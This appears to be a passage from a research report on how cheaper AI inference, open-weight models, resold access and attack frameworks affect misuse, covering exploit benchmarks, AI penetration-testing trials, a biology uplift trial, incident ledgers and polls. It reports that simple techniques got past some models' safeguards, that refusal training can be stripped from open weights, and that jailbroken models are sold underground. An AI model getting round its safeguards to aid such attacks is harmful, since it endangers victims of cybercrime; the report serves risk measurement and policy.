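The gains from capability were larger still. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 12 contracts that real attackers had robbed in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model. Among Anthropic models since Claude Opus 4.5, simulated revenue has doubled every 0.7 months. That pace may be a poor guide to ordinary targets, because the researchers chose contracts they knew were vulnerable and a few large ones can dominate the total. In the original test, two flaws accounted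 for 92% of the value.

The price of inference hardly matters for targets like these. Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by exploiting a single flaw in the original test, so the attack would have been worth trying at almost any plausible inference price. Cheaper inference mainly makes it worthwhile to attack targets that hold little money. For the most capable models, access can matter more than price. Anthropic, for example, limited who could use Mythos Preview when it introduced the model.

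### AI agents against paid security testers

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the flaws. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals received $2,000 each and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The researchers scored the professionals and the agents on the difficulty and seriousness of the flaws they found.

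| | Cost per hour | Score | Rank among 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | About $60 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | $59 | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $18.21 | 53.2 | 7 |

ARTEMIS is the researchers' own agent software, and $60 is their estimate of a typical tester's hourly pay. They emphasise the $18 version when they compare costs, but the version that beat nine of the ten professionals cost about as much per hour as a human tester. Three other agents found nothing, and two of them refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without a refusal, so safeguards added little to its costs.

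The test left out much of what a real attack involves. The university's IT staff knew about it and allowed actions that they would normally have blocked. They also gave every participant a student account, so nobody had to gain initial access. A researcher watched each agent throughout. The agents made more false reports than most of the professionals did. Of the second-placed version's findings, 18% were wrong, as were 45% of the cheaper version's. An attacker would have to spend time separating these from the real ones.

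Costs can be lower in artificial settings. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) tested three recent versions of Claude Opus on a deliberately vulnerable network and reports costs of $2.68 to $3.63 per confirmed finding. The newest version found 31 flaws for $112.40 and the oldest found 27 for $72.30, so each of the four extra findings cost about $10. Similar coverage from a junior tester would cost an estimated $1,200 to $2,400, though the researchers call that comparison illustrative. On another test network, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) put the cost of taking over one user account at $17.47, and 94% of the study's spending went on the expensive model that did the planning. The two studies count different things, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure a fall in price.

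### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, a misuser also has to carry out physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners do this work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, 77 with language models and the internet and 76 with the internet alone. The first group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

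The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| | With language models | Internet only |
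|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks and finished the cell task about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that combined the tasks. It estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or considerably increased it. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to complete the central tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

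Cheaper inference would almost certainly not have changed the result, because the participants could already use the models for free. None of them used more than 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, which would cost $70 at $50 per million tokens, the highest output price quoted earlier for late 2026. The sessions took 156 hours per person, worth $3,120 at $20 an hour, and a misuser would also have to pay for the laboratory and materials.

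Using the models more might have helped. People who used more tokens were not clearly more successful at growing cells, but this is weak evidence, since those who were struggling may have asked more questions. Even the heaviest user used far fewer than the 50 million tokens that AISI allowed for a single attempt at a cyber task. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. A better model, or one that reasoned for longer, might have avoided some of those mistakes, but the participants would still have had to do the physical work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos can show how to do something by hand.

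Results differ greatly when the whole task happens on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Beginners with access did better on every set of tasks except one, which asked for long answers about virology. Cheap models may therefore spread biological knowledge quickly without having the same effect on laboratory skill. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and tested models from 2025, so their trial doesn't show what a better model could do for a beginner today, or how many beginners could set up their own laboratory.

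### Which kinds of misuse depend on the price

The table uses the measured costs to compare how much different operations would gain from a 13-fold fall in the price of inference. For the network attacks, it assumes the $59-an-hour version of ARTEMIS and a human supervisor, paid $60 an hour, who watches either one agent or ten.

| Operation | Costs included | Before | After | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
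| Searching 2,849 smart contracts | Inference | $3,476 | $267 | 92% |
| Network attack, ten agents per supervisor | Inference and supervision | $65 per agent-hour | $11 | 84% |
| Network attack, one agent per supervisor | Inference and supervision | $119 per agent-hour | $65 | 46% |
| Propaganda that a person checks | Inference and checking | 9.4 cents per post | 8.2 cents | 13% |
| Eight weeks of novice laboratory work | Inference and time | $3,190 | $3,125 | 2% |

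Misuse is most sensitive to price when it involves an automated search through many low-value targets and software can check whether each attempt has worked. Attacks on little-used software and blackmail based on each victim's own files would become similarly price-sensitive once models can do the checking. Price matters much less for an attack on one very valuable target, because the possible gain is so large, and it matters least for work in a biological laboratory.

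The savings differ mainly because some attempts need more human work than others, and the amount needed can change quickly. The table lists the ARTEMIS agent twice, and the saving nearly doubles when one person can supervise ten agents. If a model became reliable enough to post propaganda without human review, the cost of writing it would fall almost in proportion to the price of inference.

Criminals who lack the skill to run such operations may be able to buy it. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) predicts that most small-time criminals won't become expert hackers but will use AI-based services that prepare scam messages, adapt published attacks and guide them after a break-in. The developer of such a service can spread the cost of skilled labour over all its customers, so inference makes up a larger share of each attack's cost.

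## Where cheap capability can be had

Someone with little money can use a developer's cheaper models, pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model, run a small model at home, or use an expensive model through somebody else's account. These routes differ in price and in whether anyone can see what the user is doing and stop it.

### The developer's own cheap models

Large developers sell small models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, alongside their flagships. Many developers also offer a free plan, usually with limits on the number of requests and the choice of model. A free plan may be enough for someone who only asks questions, but not for someone running an agent on a long cyber task.

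A developer that hosts its own model keeps some control over how people use it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, mentions monitoring, user bans, and classifiers that flag or block dangerous requests. The developer can also improve these safeguards later, withdraw the model, or choose its customers. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, so a criminal could not have signed up for it at any price. The trusted defenders who got access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it.

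These controls don't stop everyone. The closed models behind the ARTEMIS agent, described earlier, never refused. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. However, Anthropic was testing its own product against a rival's, and a determined attacker would try more than simple techniques.

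### Open-weight models from competing hosts

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how this can make a model available even when its developer runs short of computing capacity. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its capacity. It still planned to release the weights by 27 July, which would let other companies serve the customers it couldn't.

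Hosted open-weight models can be very cheap. Hegghammer's *Are local LLMs worth it?* (2026) quotes $0.26 per task for a recent version of DeepSeek's Flash model and $7.63 for Claude Fable. The price advantage is smaller near the frontier. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), one open-weight model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 30% as much per token. At Epoch AI's rate of a 13-fold drop per year, the cost of a fixed score falls by the same 70% in less than six months.

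Hard tasks can be expensive even on a free model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 needed about $1,000 of computing for one demanding browser-security task.

A host can refuse requests and ban customers, just as a developer can. But a banned customer can move to another host that offers the same model, so access depends mostly on the least strict host. Some hosts promise not to store conversations, and Hegghammer, an academic who works with jihadi propaganda, recommends them for sensitive material. These hosts can still block requests as they arrive, but they can't search old conversations for signs of misuse.

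The refusals that developers train into open-weight models are a weak barrier. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, or biology tasks with possible harmful uses, that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some cyber tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. People with the weights can often remove the refusal training altogether, and the developer cannot recall their copies.

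### A model on a personal computer

Nobody can monitor a model that runs on the user's own machine, and the user pays nothing per token. The main expense is hardware. Hegghammer paid £1,500 for two used graphics cards with a combined 48 gigabytes of memory. A new high-end gaming card, at about $2,500, costs as much as 9,600 tasks on the hosted DeepSeek model, excluding electricity. A misuser with a small budget would therefore run a model locally mainly for secrecy, or because they already own a suitable computer.

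The strongest model that Hegghammer can run at a reasonable speed is Qwen 3.8 27B, which produces at least 50 tokens a second on his cards. At 50 tokens a second, a million tokens of output take about five and a half hours. He thinks the model could do about 70% of the tasks he gives to agents, but he often can't tell in advance which ones.

*Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) describes similar problems in a small software business. A professional graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis still doesn't trust the models to work unsupervised. They can get stuck in endless loops or make things up, especially when users compress them to fit a consumer card. A misuser would therefore still have to do some of the work that AI was supposed to take over.

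The best open-weight models are far too large for consumer hardware. Hegghammer estimates that a private machine able to run GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 would cost £30,000 to £40,000. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token cyber run on hosted GLM-5.2 at about $46, so the price of the machine would buy roughly a thousand such runs.

### Resold and stolen access

A person can also use an expensive model through a stolen login, a stolen API key (the code that lets a program charge its requests to an account), or an account that a reseller shares among several buyers. Officials have reported that attackers have used resold access.

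The main attraction of resold access may be that the developer has checked the identity of the account's owner, not of the person using it. A banned user could get back in this way, and so could someone the developer would never have accepted as a customer. The lower price may matter less. If the cost of a fixed score falls 13-fold a year, a reseller who charges half price makes an ability affordable only about three months sooner, and one who offers a 90% discount makes it affordable about eleven months sooner.

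The developer still receives every request, though, so its classifiers and monitoring still work. The account's owner may notice the bill, and the account may close partway through a long project. A buyer also has little way to tell whether a reseller is providing the promised model or a cheaper one.

### Delay at equal score

The delay at equal score is the time between the first closed model to reach a score and the first open-weight model to match it, regardless of what either costs to run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

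Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. On 3 December Kimi was still the best open-weight model, and 93 days had passed since Claude Fable 5.1 reached 337. Raschka reports both the 64-day wait for an open-weight model with that score and the 93-day lag of the best open-weight model on 3 December.

The second number grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If each new open-weight record is L days behind when it comes out, and a new one appears every D days, the average delay over time is

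L + D/2

With L = 64 and, say, D = 90, the average is 109 days. This explains part of the disagreement between published delays:

| Comparison | Measured up to | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general index | Release of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka, general index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, general index | Average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
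| AISI, separate cyber tasks | Release of GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | Release of GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

Epoch AI's cyber estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which places GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the cyber index, among closed models with known release dates. Stewart reports scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, released in April. Those releases came roughly six to seven months before October. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, only about four or five months after the closed models with similar scores. Some scores on the index also rest on just a few tests.

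AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on 70 separate cyber tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, from the previous November. In a 32-step attack on a corporate network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Through most of 2025, open-weight models trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests, so they seem to be catching up in cybersecurity. They may take longer to match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, considered GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

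The measured delay also depends on the test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* put the delay at 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. A misuser's task is more like a private test, because no developer has tuned the model for it.

A few months can mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. Mozilla estimates from METR's data that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind on the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The ratio between the two is then

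2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

so closed models can handle tasks about 74% longer.

### Delay at equal cost

The delay at equal cost is the time between the first closed model to reach a given score within a given budget and the first open-weight model to do so within the same budget. At small budgets the delay can be negative, because an open-weight model may be the first to reach that score at a price the user can afford.

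AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

A user with $10 per task could have paid for an average task with either open-weight model but not with either Opus model. This isn't enough to calculate the delay at equal cost, because a smaller closed model might have solved the same tasks for less than $10 even earlier. AISI used the developers' advertised prices and ran the open-weight models on other hosts, so actual costs may differ.

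The comparison puts an upper limit of eight months on the access lag for a user who can spend $1 per task. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and by July 2026 DeepSeek could do the same tasks for $0.28. The access-lag formula gives a longer lag of about a year at the 13-fold rate. However, tasks that both models solve every time are probably the easier ones, and harder tasks may take longer to become this cheap.

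### Delay until a model runs on consumer hardware

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch considered only models small enough to run on such a card and measured how much earlier a frontier model had first reached the same score.

One model from Epoch AI's data illustrates the method. EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on the science exam GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% about seven months earlier, in December 2024. Epoch AI also used a broad exam called MMLU-Pro, the Artificial Analysis index, and LMArena, where people vote on which of two answers is better.

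Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (December 2025) repeated the estimate of a delay of a year or less, and concluded that frontier capabilities would probably be widely available without restrictions within a year. That conclusion is more convincing for answering questions than for carrying out a long attack. Epoch AI warned with its original estimate that the real delay may be longer, because developers often tune small open-weight models for particular benchmarks.

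Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, includes no newer estimate for consumer hardware. Hegghammer's experience suggests that the delay has grown for agents. In October 2026 he judged his best local model stronger than any ChatGPT model from before 2025, which puts an upper limit of about 22 months on the delay. He thought the gap had widened since late 2025, when using tools became essential and many small models struggled with it. This is one user's opinion, based on older cards than the one Epoch AI considered.

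### Cheap but closed, open but expensive

Open-weight models are not always the cheapest way to reach a given score. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that the threat from open-weight models is smaller than it looks, because closed models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. He seems to mean the commercial threat to closed developers, but the argument also matters for misuse. If every model were closed, capability would still get cheaper, but it would stay behind safeguards that the developer can monitor and improve.

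Those safeguards can cost a misuser more than the tokens do. Suppose a closed model costs 10 cents a task and its developer closes the misuser's account after every 20 tasks, on average. At Musser's average of $6.84 per closure, that adds 34 cents to each task, for a total of 44 cents. The hosted DeepSeek model, at 26 cents, would be the better choice if it could do the task. If the closed model's token price then fell 13-fold, the total would only drop to 35 cents.

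A misuser who can't get past the safeguards of closed models has to wait for an open-weight model to reach the required score, and then perhaps for it to become cheap enough to run. Suppose an open-weight model gains a dangerous ability four months after a closed one and costs $1,000 per task. Someone with $1,000 can use it as soon as it is released. If the price falls 13-fold a year, someone with $100 has to wait almost eleven months more, or about 15 months in total.

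A misuser who can get past the safeguards may have a much shorter wait, because a small closed model could offer the same ability for $100 well before then. Developers have reason to protect their cheap models as carefully as their flagships, because a small model may have the same dangerous abilities as the previous year's flagship at a price far more people can afford.

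## Incident records and surveys since prices fell

Reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks have multiplied as AI has become cheaper, and British officials saw a marked rise in the autumn of 2026. Polls of US adults found no detectable increase up to September. These findings are compatible because the officials were describing attacks on organisations, mostly after the polls ended. Neither shows how much of the change is due to price.

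### Official reports

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about attackers who use "agentic offensive frameworks" in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post of 24 November. These programs direct an AI model through the steps of a break-in, and their developers originally meant them for authorised security tests. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. It said attackers' costs had fallen, largely because they could combine the frameworks with cheap, capable open models or with access from illegal resellers.

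NCSC was most worried about Artex, a framework reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Such frameworks are faster and search more thoroughly than people working without them, and they cost little to run at scale. But the weaknesses they exploited were all familiar, and NCSC thought ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

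This is the most direct official evidence that cheap AI is contributing to attacks. But Martin reports no count of attacks, so nobody can compare the size of the rise with the fall in price. The frameworks are also noisy, so their attacks are easier to detect and count than those of a careful human.

The number of AI-assisted attacks can also rise while the total number of attacks stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals carry out 1,000 attacks every month, and that the number of those attacks using AI grows from 50 to 200 as criminals change their tools. AI-assisted attacks have quadrupled, but victims are no worse off unless attacks using AI succeed more often or do more damage than the ones they replaced.

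NCSC's earlier statements were more cautious. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Six weeks later NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that experts had still not seen attackers exploit more flaws to match the surge in discoveries. The later report of a rise since September doesn't necessarily contradict this. AI-assisted attacks could have risen markedly from a low level and still lagged far behind the number of new flaws, and organisations often take weeks to discover and report a break-in.

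Serious attacks were already becoming more common before the frameworks drew this attention. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* (2025) reports that the NCSC dealt with 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. To estimate what AI added in 2026, an analyst would have to subtract the growth that would have happened without it.

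The trend also depends on which incidents an agency counts. New Zealand's NCSC reported in *Quarter Three Cyber Security Insights 2025* that incidents of potential national significance rose from 56 to 110 in one quarter, while all other reports fell from 1,259 to 1,139. The total fell by 5%, although reported financial losses more than doubled.

### A public ledger of attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is an online ledger of published reports of attacks in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. By 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries:

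| Year | Attacks | AI carried out part or all of the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

In the remaining cases, AI only assisted a person. If this pace continues, 2026 will end with about 200 attacks, 2.5 times as many as 2025. The count had tripled the year before, so growth remains fast, but its rate has not increased. The biggest change in 2026 was in the AI's role. Attacks that an AI carried out at least in part account for 66 of the 97 additional cases.

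The compilers grade the evidence that attackers used AI. They class 146 cases as confirmed, meaning that the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator reported the use of AI and had evidence such as recovered prompts. In another 110, the evidence is strong but indirect, for example when a security firm recognises code that a language model wrote. The other 33 are only suspected. Even a confirmed case doesn't show that the attack depended on AI, since a criminal who used a chatbot to polish an email might have succeeded without it.

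The entries also vary widely. Early ones include calls that faked the voices of company executives, including some failed attempts, and such calls depend little on what a language model costs. In other entries, criminals took over cloud accounts to run AI models at the owner's expense.

As its compilers say, the ledger shows which attacks people noticed and wrote up. Only 57 of its 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers. Five of the 27 cases from 2024 date from February and involve groups that used ChatGPT, so one company's decision to publish can noticeably change a year's count. Some of the growth since then is probably due to closer attention from developers and journalists.

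Other attacks never enter the record. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open-source ones to avoid being watched. If attackers move from closed models to cheap open-weight ones, developers will see less of their activity, and incident records could show fewer cases even as cheap capability spreads.

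### Software flaws and attacks

Counts of newly disclosed software flaws have risen even faster, but most of these counts measure lawful work. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026. That was roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that trusted defenders used to search for flaws. Once a software maker fixes a flaw and its customers install the fix, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them.

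*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, compares disclosed flaws with those attackers exploited. Greig (2026) gives the main figures in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Monthly disclosures of all kinds rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Over those eight months, attackers exploited 141 of the disclosed flaws, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. The monthly average rose by two-thirds, from about 10.6 to about 17.6.

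This is better evidence of misuse than the number of disclosures, but it counts flaws rather than victims, and an attacker may use one flaw against a single company or thousands.

Google's researchers attributed the increase mainly to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, and less to a flood of flaws unknown to software makers. They thought attackers might find it easier to have a model compare a program's code before and after a fix than to look for unknown flaws. Finding flaws lawfully can therefore increase attacks for a while, because attackers can use each published fix to locate the flaw and then target organisations that are slow to install the fix.

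### Polls of US adults

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, and again in September. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident.

Unlike official records, polls include people who never reported what happened to them. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) found that only 28% of scam victims had told local or state authorities and 15% had told federal law enforcement. If the federal share rose to 20%, federal reports would increase by a third even if the number of scams stayed the same.

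But "no detectable increase" is a weaker claim than the "no more likely" of Edelman's title. The smallest rise that a pair of polls can detect depends on how many people answer and how common the incidents are. If n people answer each poll, and the shares reporting an incident are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

A rise has to be about 2.5 times this standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected with 90% confidence intervals. The calculation below uses an illustrative sample of 2,000 people per poll, close to the 2,015 in a separate Ipsos survey on AI use described in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026).

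| True share in the first poll | True share needed in the second | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3% | Just over 60% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 30% | 33.7% | 12% |

Polls of this size would probably detect a modest increase in common incidents, but an increase in rare ones would have to exceed 50% to be detected. Pollsters also weight the answers to make the sample representative, which somewhat raises the smallest increase they can detect. Each percentage point represents more than 2.5 million US adults, so polls could miss a large number of new victims.

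The period a question covers also matters. Two polls three months apart that each ask about the past year have nine months in common. If the rate of incidents doubled in the last three months, the yearly total would rise by only 25%. Questions about whether something has ever happened to a person are even less sensitive to recent changes. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), which surveyed 4,682 US adults in March and April, found that about nine in ten had encountered a cyberattack or an attempted scam. A figure that high can hardly rise, even if criminals make many more attempts. The share who had lost money to a scam, 17%, would be more informative.

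Surveys that use different definitions can't be combined to show a trend. In a survey by the National Cybersecurity Alliance (2025), 44% of respondents said they had lost data or money to cybercrime, which the organisation called a 9% increase on the previous year. That could mean a relative increase from about 40% or a rise of nine percentage points from 35%. The 44% figure is far above the 17% in the Consumer Reports survey, which counted only lost money, and it predates the price falls of 2026.

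The Epoch AI and Ipsos results make it less likely that cyber incidents became much more common among ordinary Americans over the summer. They can't rule out the rise that NCSC described, because it began around the time of the second poll and affected organisations. Employees may never hear of a break-in at their company, and customers may not learn for months that attackers copied their data.

### Four causes at once

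An attack is worth trying for profit when the chance of success, p, times the gain from success, G, exceeds the inference bill, I, plus other costs, K. A lower price reduces I. A better model raises p and can also reduce K by replacing skilled labour. An open-weight model reduces K because no developer can close the attacker's account, and a ready-made framework reduces it because the attacker doesn't have to build one. Any of these changes can make an attack worthwhile, so it's impossible to tell from the number of attacks alone which one did.

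All four changes happened within a few months of one another. Peak hacking capability, for example, rose in the same autumn as the attacks. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, told organisations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw.

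| What changed in 2026 | Example |
|---|---|
| Price | OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in late July |
| Peak capability | Two models solved AISI's hardest hacking test by 1 December |
| Openness | Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November |
| Ease of use | Attackers adopted Artex and similar frameworks |

The number of software flaws disclosed each month also doubled between January and August, which gave attackers more published fixes to study, regardless of what they paid for AI.

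Attackers' choice of models suggests that price was not their main constraint in the summer. An expert quoted in Axios's *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) said in July that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open-source models, which took considerable technical skill and computing power. Yet in AISI's tests that month, a hosted DeepSeek model completed tasks for 28 cents each that cost $12.50 each with an older Claude Opus. If the expert was right, many attackers passed up a large saving because the cheaper models were harder to use or less capable.

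By November, NCSC was saying that cheap open models were part of the problem. Falling prices may have contributed, but other changes may have too. Open-weight models had improved, and Lawfare describes them as extremely useful for directing parts of an attack. The frameworks had also removed some of the technical work. An NCSC assessment of the threat up to 2027 had predicted that most groups would repurpose commercial and open-source models, and that capable open-source models would probably make it easier to build AI attack tools. That prediction concerned which models attackers could obtain, regardless of price.

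Resold access is just as ambiguous, since buyers may want the anonymity more than the discount. The underground markets that Axios describes also sell jailbroken models, whose safeguards someone has already bypassed. People who buy these models are paying to avoid refusals, and might do so even if inference were free.

Mishcon de Reya summarises Anthropic's evidence as showing that AI lets attackers with little skill work at the level of much more capable ones. This effect comes from AI's capability and ease of use, and could happen even if prices stayed the same.

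The attacks NCSC describes involve searching many networks for known weaknesses. This work is automated, repetitive and easy to check, and inference makes up most of the cost of such work. Cheaper inference is therefore a plausible cause of the autumn rise, but probably not the only one, and nobody has measured its share.

### Data that could isolate the effect of price

A sudden price cut on an existing model is the closest thing to an experiment, because the model's abilities and safeguards can stay the same. OpenAI could use the Luna cut in this way. Let L₁ and L₂ be the monthly number of confirmed misuse cases on Luna before and after the cut, and O₁ and O₂ the same for models whose price didn't change. The effect of the cut is then roughly

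(L₂ / L₁) / (O₂ / O₁)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse cases rose from 40 to 100 on Luna and from 200 to 300 on the other models. If Luna's cases had grown at the same rate as the others, they would have reached 60, so the fivefold price cut would account for the other 40, an increase of about 67%. OpenAI would also have to check that the extra misusers hadn't moved to Luna from another model, and that its staff hadn't started looking harder for misuse on Luna.

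A delay between a model's launch and the release of its weights could similarly isolate the effect of openness. But Moonshot planned a delay of only about ten days for Kimi K3, which is too short for a reliable comparison, and competition between hosts can lower the price as soon as the weights are out. To isolate the effect of ease of use, investigators could compare attacks that used the same model at the same price, with and without a framework such as Artex.

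Incident reports would need more detail to show whether lower prices have affected misuse. *AI Hacking Incidents* names the model in only 119 of its 289 cases. Even when the model is known, the price isn't, because the attacker might have paid the developer's full rate, bought discounted access from a reseller or used a stolen account for free. A useful report would include the exact model version, how the attacker got access to it, the number of tokens used, the amount paid, any framework used, how much of the work a person did, and whether the attack succeeded. Reports would also need to cover failed attempts, because cheap inference lets attackers make more of them.

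The choice of victims would also help show whether lower prices or better models are the main cause of attacks. If lower prices are, attacks should spread to victims who have less to steal, and the average gain per victim should fall as the number of victims rises. Better models should instead lead to more attacks on well-defended organisations soon after each release.

The timing of attacks could also be useful evidence. In the earlier example of an ability that first costs $2,000 a task, users with $100 could afford it after about 14 months. If attackers with that budget start using it after three months, either prices for that kind of attack are falling much faster than average or the attackers are not paying full price.

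No organisation has all of these data. Developers know what their own customers run and pay, and companies that host open-weight models could know the same, unless they have promised to keep no records. If an attacker runs a model on their own computer, investigators may have to wait for the data until police seize the machine. Developers could already publish how many accounts they close for cyber misuse each month, by model, along with total use and the number of staff who look for misuse. The last two figures would help readers tell whether a rise in closures came from more misuse, more customers or a more thorough search.

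## Whether threshold forecasts should use peak capability or capability at a fixed cost

A forecast of when AI will cross a dangerous threshold can give the date when any model first crosses it at any price, the date when crossing it costs no more than a stated sum, or both. Nobody has measured how much falling prices have added to recorded misuse, so forecasters have to choose by asking who could do harm at each date and how long defenders would have to prepare. Both dates matter for most kinds of misuse, and the later one is easiest to forecast by starting from the earlier one.

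### The case for peak capability

Peak capability gives the earliest warning because it reaches a threshold no later than capability at a fixed cost does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Astra didn't go on sale until September, so a forecaster who tracked only what $100 could buy would have had nothing to report in August.

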